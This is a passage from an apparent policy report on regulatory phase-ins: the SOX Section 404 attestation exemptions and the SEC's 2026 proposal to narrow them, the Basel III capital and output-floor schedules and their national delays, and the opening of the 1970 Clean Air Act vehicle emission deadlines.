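Congress nevertheless widened the exemption a year later. The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012 exempted a new category, emerging growth companies, from attestation for about five years after they first sell shares to the public. A company loses this status early if its annual revenue reaches $1.235 billion (the current cap), it issues more than $1 billion of debt in three years, or it becomes a "large accelerated filer", which requires a float of at least $700 million. The JOBS Act exempted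 much larger companies than Dodd-Frank had, but it set a final date for each company's exemption. New companies keep entering the category as older ones leave.

The SEC then expanded the exemption. Section 404(c) exempts companies that are neither accelerated nor large accelerated filers "as defined by the Commission", so the SEC can change who is exempt by changing those definitions. A 2020 final rule removed companies with annual revenue below $100 million and a float below $700 million from both categories. For example, a drug developer with $20 million in revenue and a $600 million float, eight times the original limit, no longer needed an attestation, though its managers still had to assess its controls.

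The SEC argued that much of the cost of attestation is fixed, so it is a greater burden for companies with little revenue. But it declined at the time to exempt every company in its broader class of "smaller reporting companies", because it worried about the reliability of their accounts.

On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed to go much further and require an attestation only from large accelerated filers (SEC, *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework*, 2026). A company would enter that category only after having a public float of at least $2 billion for two years running and reporting to the SEC for at least 60 months. About 81 per cent of public companies, with 6.5 per cent of total public float, would then be exempt.

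Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*, a review of the public comments, cites the SEC's estimate that 1,596 more companies would become exempt. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who wrote to the SEC to oppose the plan in its current form, calculates that the number of companies with an attestation would fall by 58 per cent. Together, these figures imply a drop from roughly 2,750 to 1,150.

The SEC had not adopted the proposal by early October 2026, and Mondaq's review describes it as still under consideration. In June, Mondaq's *Simplifying The Public Company Framework* suggested that the SEC could adopt it as early as the first half of 2027.

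Georgiev objects especially to the 60-month condition. GE Vernova, an energy company that separated from General Electric, has a float of $144 billion and about 75,000 employees, and it already obtains an attestation. It would no longer have to, because it has not yet reported under its own name for 60 months. The SEC could fix this by letting existing large filers keep their status, as he recommends. His broader objection, which is harder to address, is that Congress designed the relief for emerging growth companies as a temporary "on-ramp", whereas the proposal would let a company that stays below $2 billion keep its relief permanently.

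He also doubts that the SEC has the authority to make such a large change. Section 404(c) supports the proposal because it refers to the SEC's definitions, and Congress set no limit on how far the SEC could change them. But under the "major questions" doctrine, American courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic or political importance. A court might not find that permission in a provision written to exempt companies with floats below $75 million.

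### A threshold that stood still

The SEC's main argument for a $2 billion threshold is that the current $700 million threshold, chosen in 2005 to identify the largest companies and never updated, no longer does so (SEC 2026, the full text of the proposal). Companies above $700 million then made up about 18 per cent of the total and accounted for nearly 95 per cent of public float. By 2024 those shares had risen to 35.4 and 98.8 per cent. A $2 billion threshold would bring them back down to 19.2 and 93.5 per cent.

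A fixed threshold covers more companies over time because share values rise. A company whose float was $300 million in 2005 and grew by 5 per cent a year would have crossed the $700 million threshold for the strictest category in about 2022, without any decision by the SEC and even if it was no larger relative to other companies.

Part of the increase came from a fall in the number of domestic companies filing reports with the SEC, from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024. But the roughly 2,100 companies now above $700 million would still be 30 per cent of the 2004 total, so most of the increase seems to come from more companies passing that threshold. The comparison is rough, because the 2005 estimate covered companies on particular markets rather than all domestic filers.

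The share of companies above the $700 million line has grown since 2005, which supports raising the line for its original purpose of determining which companies, known as large accelerated filers, have the shortest filing deadlines. But in 2005 the SEC required attestation of every company above $75 million, or about 56 per cent of domestic companies. The proposal would return large accelerated filers to their 2005 share and require attestation only of them, reducing attestation coverage to about a third of its 2005 level.

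The $75 million attestation threshold has also stayed the same, apart from the separate exemptions for new and low-revenue companies. The SEC's increase from $700 million to $2 billion was a factor of about 2.9, which would raise the $75 million threshold to about $214 million.

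## What did the small-company audit exemption save, and what did it cost?

Small companies never had to file the attestation that Congress required in 2002, and in 2010 they were exempted from it. The exemption was a justified correction, rather than a failure of the schedule, if attestation would have cost these companies more than it was worth to their shareholders and others who rely on their accounts.

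The question is hard to answer directly because few small companies have ever bought an attestation. According to the SEC, at most about 7 per cent of exempt companies obtained one voluntarily between 2005 and 2011, and fewer than 6 per cent did in 2024. The low take-up is an argument for the exemption, because managers know their own companies' costs and most chose not to pay. But managers have little reason to count benefits to people outside the company, such as investors' greater confidence in the market. Most of the other evidence comes from companies that were just above a size limit or that crossed one.

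### What companies saved

Companies do not disclose what they pay for attestation, because the auditor examines the controls and the accounts together and charges one fee. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, therefore looked at how total audit fees changed when companies lost their exemption. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) used a random sample of companies that lost it between 2020 and 2022, and found fee data for 98 of them. The median increase in the year they lost the exemption was $219,000, or 13 per cent. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, possibly because some companies paid their auditors for a trial assessment.

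GAO warns that its sample is too small to generalise to all American public companies. Companies also tend to lose the exemption by growing, and a larger company needs a larger audit anyway. When GAO controlled for each company's revenue in a regression, fees were still 19 per cent higher without the exemption. This is better evidence than the raw increase, but it is still a correlation. For instance, a company that leaves emerging growth status loses other relief at the same time, which may also raise its audit fee.

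Other estimates are similar or lower. The SEC put the total cost of attestation at $210,000 per company per year in 2019, and it cites a 2017 study that found audit fees rose by 8.8 per cent, or about $100,000. That study left out the cost of consultants and the company's own staff, which can be large. One biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fee from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. The total increase of $900,000 would be a large expense for a company with nothing to sell yet, though the estimate may be too high, since the company had lobbied the SEC on the subject.

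Audit fees rose even at exempt companies, according to the University of Kansas' *Sarbanes-Oxley increased audit costs even for firms not under the regulation* (2018). Ettredge, one of the researchers, said these companies were "paying more and possibly getting no benefit". The difference in fees between exempt and non-exempt companies therefore measures what the exemption saved, but understates what the Act as a whole cost small companies.

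### Staying below the threshold

An exemption based on size gives companies near the limit a reason to stay small. The SEC's test uses a company's public float on one day a year, the last business day of its second fiscal quarter. A company with 10 million outside shares at $7.80 each has a float of $78 million. If it buys back 500,000 of them for $3.9 million before that day, its float falls to $74.1 million and it remains exempt.

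Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found signs of this behaviour, as Dharmapala (2023) explains in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*. They compared 806 exempt companies with 485 slightly larger ones that had to comply, from 2003 to 2005. The exempt companies invested less, paid out more to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings in the quarter when the SEC's test applied. Gao (2016) later found that companies likely to face high compliance costs classified more of their shares as belonging to insiders, which lowers the reported float without changing the business.

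Dharmapala measured how common such avoidance was. He counted the companies in each $1 million band of float from $50 million to $150 million, fitted a smooth curve to the bands further from the $75 million threshold, and checked whether more companies sat just below the threshold than the curve predicted. He found no excess before 2003. From 2003 to 2015, the curve predicted 1,121 observations (one per company per year) between $66 million and $75 million, and he found 151 more, an excess of about 13 per cent.

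The threshold very probably caused the excess, which appeared only once the threshold mattered. Attestation was only part of the reason, since companies below $75 million also had later filing deadlines and, from 2008, simpler disclosures. Dharmapala thinks the modest size of the excess casts doubt on claims that the rules were a heavy burden, though he acknowledges that holding down their float may have been expensive for companies.

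Nearly all of the excess dates from 2003 to 2009. It almost disappears from 2010 to 2015, even though the exemption became permanent in 2010 and staying below the threshold was then worth more than another year's delay. Attestation had probably become cheaper. Crossing the threshold also added less work than before, because small companies had been producing the managers' report since 2007.

Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, used the same behaviour to estimate what regulation costs a company. In their model, a company holds down its float by replacing shares with debt, and does so only if the extra debt costs less than the regulation it avoids. The two costs are about equal for the largest company still willing to do this, so the cost of its extra debt can be used to estimate the cost of the regulation. For 2003 to 2007, they estimate that this company would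 otherwise have had a float of $95 million, and that avoiding Section 404 and the earlier filing deadlines was worth $122,000 a year to it.

The $122,000 is the cost to the company minus any benefit it gets from compliance, such as cheaper capital. It excludes benefits to the wider public and depends on another study's estimate of the cost of excess debt. The published version, *Regulatory costs of being public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024), puts the cost of each of three sets of rules at 1.2 to 1.8 per cent of market value for companies near the relevant threshold.

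Gao, Wu and Zimmerman found that companies cut investment to stay exempt, while Ewens and colleagues found no significant change. Society probably loses little if companies only swap shares for debt, but if they give up profitable projects, the exemption has a cost that doesn't appear in audit fees.

Supporters of the exemption also argue that attestation discourages companies from going public. Ewens and colleagues estimate that removing the Sarbanes-Oxley rules would have raised a venture-backed company's yearly chance of going public after 2000 only from 0.95 to 0.96 per cent. Many of these companies were small enough to be exempt, so the estimate doesn't show how requiring attestation would have affected them.

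Avoidance makes it harder to compare companies just above and just below $75 million, because the two groups differ if the companies with the most to fear from an auditor keep their float down. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, Iliev (2010) avoided this problem by using each company's float in 2002, before anyone had a reason to adjust it, to predict whether the company had to comply in 2004. His sample had 301 companies. According to Ewens and colleagues, he found that Section 404 raised audit fees by 98 per cent, which they convert to about $132,000 for a company near the threshold.

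Iliev also found that companies reported their earnings more conservatively, as the Act intended, but that compliance on balance reduced the market value of small companies. This is probably the best evidence for the exemption, because his design supports a causal conclusion and share prices reflect both the gains shareholders expect from better controls and the costs. However, he studied the rule when auditors were still using the first, most expensive standard. Companies above the threshold in 2004 also had to start the managers' report and the attestation together, so his estimates combine the effects of both.

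### What investors lost

In its 2026 proposal, the SEC quotes its staff's 2011 conclusion that auditors' testing had generally found weaknesses that managers had not disclosed. Such weaknesses are hard to count in exempt companies because no auditor is looking for them. Researchers can more easily count restatements, which are corrections to published accounts, and the weaknesses that managers do disclose. The table combines the SEC's recent figures on weak controls with its earlier figures on restatements.

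| Type of company | Attestation required? | Managers report weak controls in a typical year | Weak controls four years running, to 2024 | Material restatements per year, 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-accelerated filer | No | 42% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Accelerated filer | Yes | 16% | 4% | 2.7% |
| Large accelerated filer | Yes | 5% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

Managers of exempt companies report weak controls far more often, and many do so year after year, so disclosure alone evidently doesn't make every company fix its controls. But the SEC notes that small, young and loss-making companies are more likely to have weak controls anyway, so these figures can't show that the exemption caused the difference.

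Restatement rates are almost the same on either side of the $75 million threshold, which suggests that attestation made little difference there. The restatement column excludes emerging growth companies, which are also exempt. They restated at a rate of 4 per cent, but they are also younger. Many non-accelerated filers have little or no revenue, and the SEC notes that such companies restate less often. Exempt companies with ordinary sales could therefore restate more often than the average for all exempt companies.

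GAO examined a random sample of 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73 per cent) cited both ineffective controls and specific serious weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 non-exempt companies (59 per cent). A gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven even if the two groups did not differ. Every company in the sample had restated its accounts, so the comparison cannot show whether exempt companies restate more often. GAO does not claim that the sample represents all restatements.

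Auditors also miss many weaknesses in companies' controls. GAO summarises a study by Radu and Zanella (2023) of companies that later restated their accounts. Only 34 per cent had received an adverse opinion on their controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The auditors of the other 66 per cent had approved the controls and changed their opinion only after the problem became public.

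The closest thing to a direct test of removing attestation comes from 2020, when the SEC exempted low-revenue companies. The SEC cites a study that compared the newly exempt companies with those that still had to comply. Far fewer of the exempt companies obtained attestations, but the study found no significant difference in the quality of their financial reporting or in the weaknesses their managers reported. Because a rule change caused the drop in attestations, the study is better evidence about cause than the table.

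This evidence is still limited for small companies in general. Auditors had recently tested the newly exempt companies' controls, and the SEC expects any decline after an exemption to be gradual. Managers' reports are also a poor test, because a manager who stops looking for weaknesses will report fewer of them.

Investors may also lose if they trust unaudited controls less and pay less for the shares. Several studies that GAO reviewed found that emerging growth companies sold their first shares at larger discounts, or that their shares had a wider gap between buying and selling prices, both of which are signs of uncertainty. But the 2012 law relaxed several disclosure rules for these companies at once, so the studies cannot isolate the effect of attestation.

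### How cheaper audits changed the case

The PCAOB's Auditing Standard No. 5, from 2007, removed procedures that the board considered unnecessary. GAO cites a study of companies that lost their exemption between 2004 and 2007. Their audit fees rose by more than 50 per cent in the year of the change, compared with about 8 per cent at companies that already complied. GAO's own figure for 2020 to 2022, noted above, is 13 per cent.

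The new standard probably explains only part of this difference. *Audit fee premium and auditor change* found that the extra fees paid by the smaller companies subject to attestation jumped in the first years but began to fall during 2006, before the standard changed, perhaps because auditors and companies were gaining experience. The earlier figure also includes companies that had to start producing the managers' report in the same year, whereas GAO's companies were already producing one.

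Even so, an early cost figure can justify a deferral without justifying a permanent exemption. Suppose attestation prevents $150,000 of harm per company each year, and costs $250,000 a year under the first standard but $100,000 under the second. Exempting a company until the second standard takes effect saves $100,000 a year, but keeping the exemption afterwards loses $50,000 a year. A government that looked only at the $250,000 figure would make the exemption permanent and miss that later loss.

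The SEC notes that auditors must now consider a company's controls when they audit its accounts, even if they don't have to give an opinion on the controls. This may have reduced both the added benefit and the cost of attestation, and the SEC warns that studies from the 2000s may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of its new proposal.

Costs also may not have stayed down. Auditors and finance executives told GAO that costs had risen again because PCAOB inspectors were asking for more documentation. A member of one company's audit committee said that its auditor spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while the fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. PCAOB officials replied that neither the standard nor their approach to inspections had changed, and GAO found no significant change in audit fees in its sample from 2019 to 2023.

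On this evidence, Congress had a reasonable case in 2010 for exempting companies below $75 million. The best causal study showed that Section 404 reduced their value, and nobody has shown an equally clear loss to investors from exempting them. The case for making the exemption permanent was weaker, because the main estimates came from a period when attestation was unusually expensive. Shavell suggested limiting exemptions for old power plants or requiring evidence for continuing them, and that approach would have suited these companies too.

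The same evidence is a weak basis for the SEC's 2026 proposal, which would exempt companies many times larger. The SEC expects attestation to cost these companies more in dollars but less relative to their size. It also argues that they need attestation less, because they generally have better controls and more analysts watching them. At the SEC's 2019 figure of $210,000 each, which is probably too low for companies of this size, the 1,596 newly exempt companies would save about $335 million a year, less than a fifth of the $1.9 billion the SEC expects the whole proposal to save.

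In 2013 GAO reported that attestation costs had fallen since 2004 for companies of all sizes, and that exempt companies generally restated their accounts at a higher rate than others. But the exemption did not depend on GAO's findings, and Congress had already widened it in 2012.

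## Did the Basel III schedule for banks hold?

Basel III is an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. Central bank governors and bank supervisors agreed on its main numbers in 2010, and the Basel Committee, a forum of bank regulators, added a second package in 2017. Countries mostly kept to the capital schedule in the first package. The second started two years late in the European Union, is due to start four years late in Britain, and has no start date in the United States.

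A bank's capital is roughly what its shareholders would have left if it paid everyone it owes. A bank with $100 million of loans and $93 million of deposits has $7 million of capital, and can lose that much before its depositors are at risk. Regulators set the capital requirement as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, which they calculate by multiplying each asset by a weight that is lower for safer assets. Suppose a bank has lent $100 million to companies at a weight of 100 per cent and $200 million to home buyers at 35 per cent, and owns $50 million of government bonds at a weight of zero. Its risk-weighted assets are $170 million, so a 7 per cent requirement means $11.9 million of capital.

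### The 2010 schedule

The agreement raised the minimum for common equity, the kind of capital that absorbs losses best, from 2 to 4.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets. It also added a buffer of 2.5 per cent. A bank may draw on the buffer, but the limits on its dividends and bonuses tighten as it gets closer to the minimum. The steps appear in *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital* (2010), a press release from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee.

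| From 1 January | Minimum common equity | Buffer | Total | Share of deductions applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3.5% | – | 3.5% | – |
| 2014 | 4.0% | – | 4.0% | 20% |
| 2015 | 4.5% | – | 4.5% | 40% |
| 2016 | 4.5% | 0.625% | 5.125% | 60% |
| 2017 | 4.5% | 1.25% | 5.75% | 80% |
| 2018 | 4.5% | 1.875% | 6.375% | 100% |
| 2019 | 4.5% | 2.5% | 7.0% | 100% |

The deductions in the last column make the schedule steeper than it looks. These are items, such as some expected tax savings, that a bank must subtract from its capital because they may be worth little in a crisis. If national rules had deducted nothing, a bank with $7 million of equity, including $1 million of such savings, could count $6.8 million toward its capital in 2014 but only $6 million in 2018.

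The governors also grandfathered older securities that no longer qualified as capital. Banks could count up to 90 per cent of them in 2013, and this limit would fall by ten percentage points each year, reaching zero in 2022. Only securities issued before the announcement on 12 September 2010 were eligible, so banks had no time to issue more under the old rule.

Two further rules covered liquidity, a bank's ability to pay out cash when depositors and lenders want it. One required enough easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals and was due to take effect in 2015. The other required stable long-term funding and was due to take effect in 2018. Banks had to report their figures under both rules for several years before either became binding.

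The capital dates held fairly well. The EU and the largest American banks started in January 2014, a year late, and other American banks started in 2015. The full 7 per cent still applied in both places from January 2019, as planned. The liquidity dates held less well. In January 2013 the governors let banks meet only 60 per cent of the first liquidity rule in 2015, rising by ten points a year to 100 per cent in 2019. The EU and the United States did not apply the second rule until mid-2021.

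### What the slow pace saved

Banks can raise their capital ratios by keeping profits, selling shares or lending less, and regulators worried that banks would cut lending during a weak recovery. The Committee and the Financial Stability Board, another international body, asked economists from central banks to estimate the economic damage. The Macroeconomic Assessment Group's *Assessing the macroeconomic impact of the transition to stronger capital and liquidity* (2010) combined 97 sets of model results. It assumed that banks had to raise their ratios from 5.7 per cent, the average for large banks at the end of 2009, to 7 per cent.

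| Length of phase-in | Largest fall in output | When it occurs | Reduction in yearly growth until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 0.22% | 35th quarter | 0.03 percentage points |
| 4 years | 0.25% | 18th quarter | 0.05 percentage points |
| 2 years | 0.29% | 10th quarter | 0.11 percentage points |

At the worst point, an economy that produces $1 trillion a year would lose $2.2 billion a year in output under the slowest schedule and $2.9 billion under the fastest. The group said that the amounts "do not differ greatly". These dollar figures are medians, and the models' estimates varied widely. For each percentage point of capital added over eight years, three-fifths of the models showed output falling by between 0.07 and 0.30 per cent, but some showed it falling by more than 0.50 per cent.

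The group counted only the costs of the transition, though it expected the benefits of safer banks to be larger. We can use its figures to estimate roughly how large those benefits must be to justify a faster schedule. If its median paths are treated as straight lines, an eight-year phase-in saves about half of one per cent of a year's output over the first eight years, compared with a four-year one. But banks have less capital along the way, and the total shortfall is equivalent to going without the full increase for two years. The faster schedule is therefore better if the full increase prevents crisis losses of more than about a quarter of one per cent of output a year. If a banking crisis costs 25 per cent of a year's output, the increase would reach that threshold by cutting the yearly chance of a crisis by one percentage point, which would not have seemed far-fetched soon after 2008.

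### Why banks did not wait for 2019

The estimates also depend on whether banks take all the time the schedule allows. The group assumed they would aim at the final target rather than at each yearly step. It warned that some might go faster to prove their strength to investors, "particularly if their competitors are doing the same".

By mid-2015, according to the Basel Committee's regular monitoring, all the large international banks in its sample had reached the 7 per cent that the rules would not require until 2019. Analysts compared banks on "fully loaded" ratios, calculated as if the final rules already applied. A bank with a fully loaded ratio of 6 per cent in 2013 was well above the legal minimum of 3.5 per cent, but investors could see that it was behind a rival at 9 per cent, so the interim steps probably mattered little to it.

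Regulators, as well as investors, pressed banks to raise their capital early. The 2010 agreement called for banks below 7 per cent to hold back earnings until they reached it, and encouraged countries to shorten the transition where they could. In late 2011 European regulators told large banks to reach 9 per cent, on a different definition of capital, by June 2012. The Federal Reserve could stop a large American bank from raising its dividend if the bank did badly in a stress test. This regulatory pressure is hard to separate from market pressure, and both were stronger because everyone already knew the final number.

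Early compliance also reduced the potential benefit of the long schedule. If most large banks took about four years, the effect on output was probably closer to the group's four-year estimate than to its eight-year one. The later dates would then have helped mainly the weaker banks, which needed the time.

### The output floor

The 2017 package dealt with a different weakness. Large banks may use their own models to calculate risk weights, and a bank with an optimistic model can hold less capital. The *output floor* limits this advantage. The bank must also calculate its risk-weighted assets with the regulators' standard formula, and the figure used for its capital requirement can't be lower than a set percentage of that result.

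The Basel Committee's *Transitional arrangements* sets a floor for each year on a bank's risk-weighted assets, as a percentage of the standard formula's figure. During the phase-in, it also lets national supervisors limit the resulting increase to 25 per cent of the bank's own figure. If a bank's model gives 50 and the standard formula gives 100, a supervisor could limit the increase to 12.5, for a total of 62.5.

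| From 1 January | Floor | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8% | Capital at 8% with the optional limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | 50 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2024 | 55% | 55 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 2025 | 60% | 60 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 2026 | 65% | 65 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 2027 | 70% | 70 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| 2028 | 72.5% | 72.5 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The first step requires no increase from this bank, but it makes the bank calculate the standard figure, so the bank and its supervisor can see how far it is from the last step. The optional limit leaves 0.8 of the total increase of 1.8 for a single day in 2028, which gives the bank more reason to ask for a postponement than another small step would.

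### How the second schedule slipped

The floor was originally due to start in January 2022. In March 2020, the governors moved every date back by a year because of the pandemic, and they have not formally changed the dates since. But the Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force (Basel Committee, 2025), so each country must turn them into law, and many did so late. By the end of September 2025, the floor was in effect in about 80 per cent of member jurisdictions, and new rules on trading risk in nearly 40 per cent.

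The EU's floor started at 50 per cent in January 2025 and is due to reach 72.5 per cent in 2030. The EU also made the calculation of the floor more lenient until the end of 2032. For example, a company without a credit rating normally has a standard risk weight of 100 per cent, but banks may use 65 per cent if their own models rate the company as low risk. The floor can therefore reach its final percentage in 2030 while still applying to a smaller base.

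Britain has moved its start to January 2027 but kept its end date. At a seminar held by Eurofi, a European forum on financial policy, a regulator said that the full floor should still apply in 2030, as originally planned, according to the summary *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2026). If British banks join the original path in 2027, their first step will be 60 per cent. Keeping the end date is better than moving every date, because it doesn't reward a late start with a later finish.

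The United States has not started its phase-in. In 2023 its regulators proposed rules that the Federal Reserve estimated would raise capital requirements at the affected banks by about 16 per cent. The increase met strong opposition, and a revised plan in 2024 cut it to 9 per cent for the largest banks. In March 2026, three agencies rescinded the 2023 version and proposed new rules (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). These omit the output floor, and Wilkes (2026), in the trade publication Risk.net's feature *Europe's next chore*, thought this left the EU with difficult decisions about its own floor.

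On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected to finalise the rules "shortly". EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* notes that she gave no date.

### How one country's delay justifies another's

The longest series of postponements concerns the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, the part of Basel III covering the shares, bonds and derivatives that banks hold for trading. The EU first required banks to report their figures under the new method, as an interim step. A law that entered into force in July 2024 made the capital requirement binding from January 2025, but let the European Commission postpone the start by up to two years if other countries fell behind.

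The Commission took the first of those one-year delays in the same month, because the United States had not said when or how it would apply the rules. It took the second in June 2025. Maria Luís Albuquerque, the commissioner for financial services, promised that the EU would not join "a race-to-the-bottom", but said in the same statement that delays elsewhere made another year necessary (European Commission, *Commission proposes to postpone by one additional year the market risk prudential*, 2025).

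That left January 2027 as the final date, which the Commission had no power to move again. But the same law let it change the content of the rules for up to three years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), adopted on 4 June, used this power to introduce a multiplier for any bank whose requirement would rise. If a bank needs €100 million under the old method and €130 million under the new one, a multiplier of about 0.77 brings its requirement back to €100 million. A bank whose requirement would fall to €90 million doesn't need the multiplier and keeps the reduction.

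The new rules therefore take legal effect on time, but they are not meant to make any bank hold more capital for trading risk until 2030. AFME, a lobby group for banks in European financial markets, welcomed the measure, saying it "effectively offsets" the increases. The two-year limit on postponement proved weak because the Commission could get much the same result by changing the level of the requirement instead of its date.

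Britain gave a similar reason for its own delay. The regulator at the Eurofi seminar said that banks could keep their existing trading-risk models until January 2028 so that Britain could align with the American rules if it chose. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) reports that the EU was waiting to see what Britain and the United States would do. Canada had started its output floor early, but in February 2025 its regulator paused further increases until further notice, leaving the floor at 67.5 per cent and citing uncertainty about other countries' plans. Other countries were mostly waiting for the United States, though American banks also argued that the 2023 proposal was stricter than the rules their foreign rivals faced.

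The argument has some merit. A trader can book the same derivative in London, Paris or New York, so a country that raises the cost alone may lose business without making the world's banks much safer. A loan to a local bakery is harder to move abroad, which may explain why the EU delayed its trading rules but not most of the others. Other claims of disadvantage are harder to check. Another speaker at the seminar said that European banks held capital equal to about 16 per cent of risk-weighted assets and American banks about 13 per cent, and blamed extra European requirements. A regulator replied that such comparisons may mislead and that lobbying by large international banks often drives the differences between countries. A Japanese industry representative reported that large banks in Japan had applied the rules in full since March 2024 and that their capital ratios had stayed stable.

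No single government controls a trigger that depends on other countries, and if they all wait for each other, the delay can last indefinitely. Waiting has also made the rules harder to apply. The new trading rules require a bank to hold extra capital for any risk that it can't support with enough real market prices. Data companies could collect those prices from many banks, but the Commission reports that few have developed the service, partly because major countries have delayed and few banks use the new models. The Commission then cites this shortage as a reason for relief.

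The temporary relief may also become permanent. *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026) reported in mid-May, before the Commission had adopted the relief, that the Commission would start work on new rules later in the year to match the United States. By October, *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) found that the relief had done little to encourage European banks to use their own models. That isn't surprising, since a bank that builds a model for a three-year regime may have to rebuild it in the fourth year.

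Work on the permanent version continued through the autumn. *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end* (Wilkes, 2026) reported in November that officials and banks had discussed changes to one of the tests for models and to the charge for defaults. On 3 December, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Commission would probably drop a discount for the standard method, while banks wanted credit for spreading their risks across asset types.

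The June measure, however, expires on 31 December 2029, after the maximum three years that the law allows. The full rules should therefore apply in 2030 unless the EU passes a new law first. Wilkes (2026), in *EU’s plan to get competitive faces big legislative hurdles*, doubted that the wider package of banking reforms could deliver results quickly, but lawmakers have three years and the industry has strongly urged them to act.

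### Relief that outlasted its reason

Two smaller concessions from the first package had no end date. The first is an EU discount on the capital required for loans to small firms, which took effect in January 2014. Lawmakers feared that higher capital requirements would make banks lend less to small businesses during the recovery, so they let banks multiply the requirement for these loans by 0.7619. This factor is the old total requirement, 8 per cent, divided by the new one including the buffer, 10.5 per cent. The discount was therefore meant to keep the capital requirement for small-firm loans at its old level.

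However, the full discount applied immediately, while the international schedule phased in the buffer from 2016 to 2019. On that schedule, a bank in 2014 needed 8 per cent before the discount and about 6.1 per cent after it. For the first five years, the relief was larger than the increase it was meant to cancel.

In a review required by the law, the European Banking Authority reported in 2016 that it had found no evidence of extra lending to small firms compared with large ones, though its data were limited. Lawmakers then expanded the discount. Since 2020 it has applied in full to the first €2.5 million lent to a firm, up from €1.5 million, with a smaller discount on anything above that. Lawmakers introduced the discount to protect lending in a recovery that ended long ago. There may be a separate, permanent case for a lower weight based on risk, because many small firms are unlikely to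 fail at the same time.

The American concession concerned unrealised losses, which are falls in the value of bonds that a bank has not yet sold. The 2013 rules let all but the largest American banks make a one-time choice to leave most unrealised gains and losses out of their capital. In 2019 regulators extended the choice to most banks with less than $700 billion in assets. The reasoning was that a bond usually recovers its value by the time it is repaid, so counting every change in interest rates would make capital fluctuate needlessly. This reasoning is sensible if the bank can hold the bond until then.

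Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and had about $209 billion in assets. It had put a large share of its deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose sharply in 2022. By the end of that year it had unrealised losses of about $2.5 billion on bonds it classed as available for sale, and the opt-out kept those losses out of its capital. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise money. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

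The opt-out alone does not explain the failure. Counting the $2.5 billion of losses, or about $1.9 billion after tax, would have lowered the bank's common equity ratio from about 12 per cent to a little over 10, still well above the requirement. The bank also had about $15 billion of losses on bonds that it planned to hold until repayment, which would not have counted even without the opt-out. Still, without the opt-out, the bank's capital ratio would have fallen throughout 2022, giving managers a reason to raise money or sell bonds earlier and supervisors a reason to insist that they did.

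The relief had no condition to end it when losses became large. The 2023 proposal would have removed the opt-out over three years for banks with at least $100 billion in assets, but regulators rescinded it. Any such change now has to wait for the American rules that Bowman expects to finalise shortly.

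## How did vehicle emissions standards tighten in steps?

The exhaust limits that the US Congress set in 1970 were harder to prepare for than a higher capital requirement, which a bank can meet by keeping more of its profits. No car on sale could meet the exhaust limits, and the equipment needed to do so was still experimental. All the original dates slipped, but by 1981 new cars met two of the three limits and a relaxed version of the third.

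### The deadlines of 1970

The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 91-604* (1970), which rewrote much of the Clean Air Act, required new cars from the 1975 model year to emit at least 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) than the 1970 standards allowed. From the 1976 model year, new cars also had to emit at least 90 per cent less nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help to form smog, than 1971 cars actually emitted. A maker could not sell a model without a certificate of compliance.

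The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on the first deadline in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) and said Congress meant the limits to "force the state of the art". A cabinet secretary had testified in 1967 that emissions technology tended to "meander along" until regulation pulled it forward. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay the technology.

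The Act also let makers ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend a deadline for one year. The EPA had 60 days to decide, and could agree only if all four of these conditions held:

- The suspension was essential to the public interest, or to public health and welfare.
- Makers had tried in good faith to comply.
- The applicant had shown that effective technology was not available in time.
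- Neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor other information indicated that it was.

If the EPA suspended a limit, it had to set an interim one as strict as available technology allowed, taking cost into account. Congress also let the EPA define "model year" so that manufacturers could not escape a deadline by building cars early.

### Who had to prove that the technology was ready

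Five carmakers applied in the spring of 1972 to have the emissions limits suspended, and the EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused them all in May. Of the 500 test cars he had data on, only one had met the limits, and none had been driven 50,000 miles, the distance over which a car had to stay within them.

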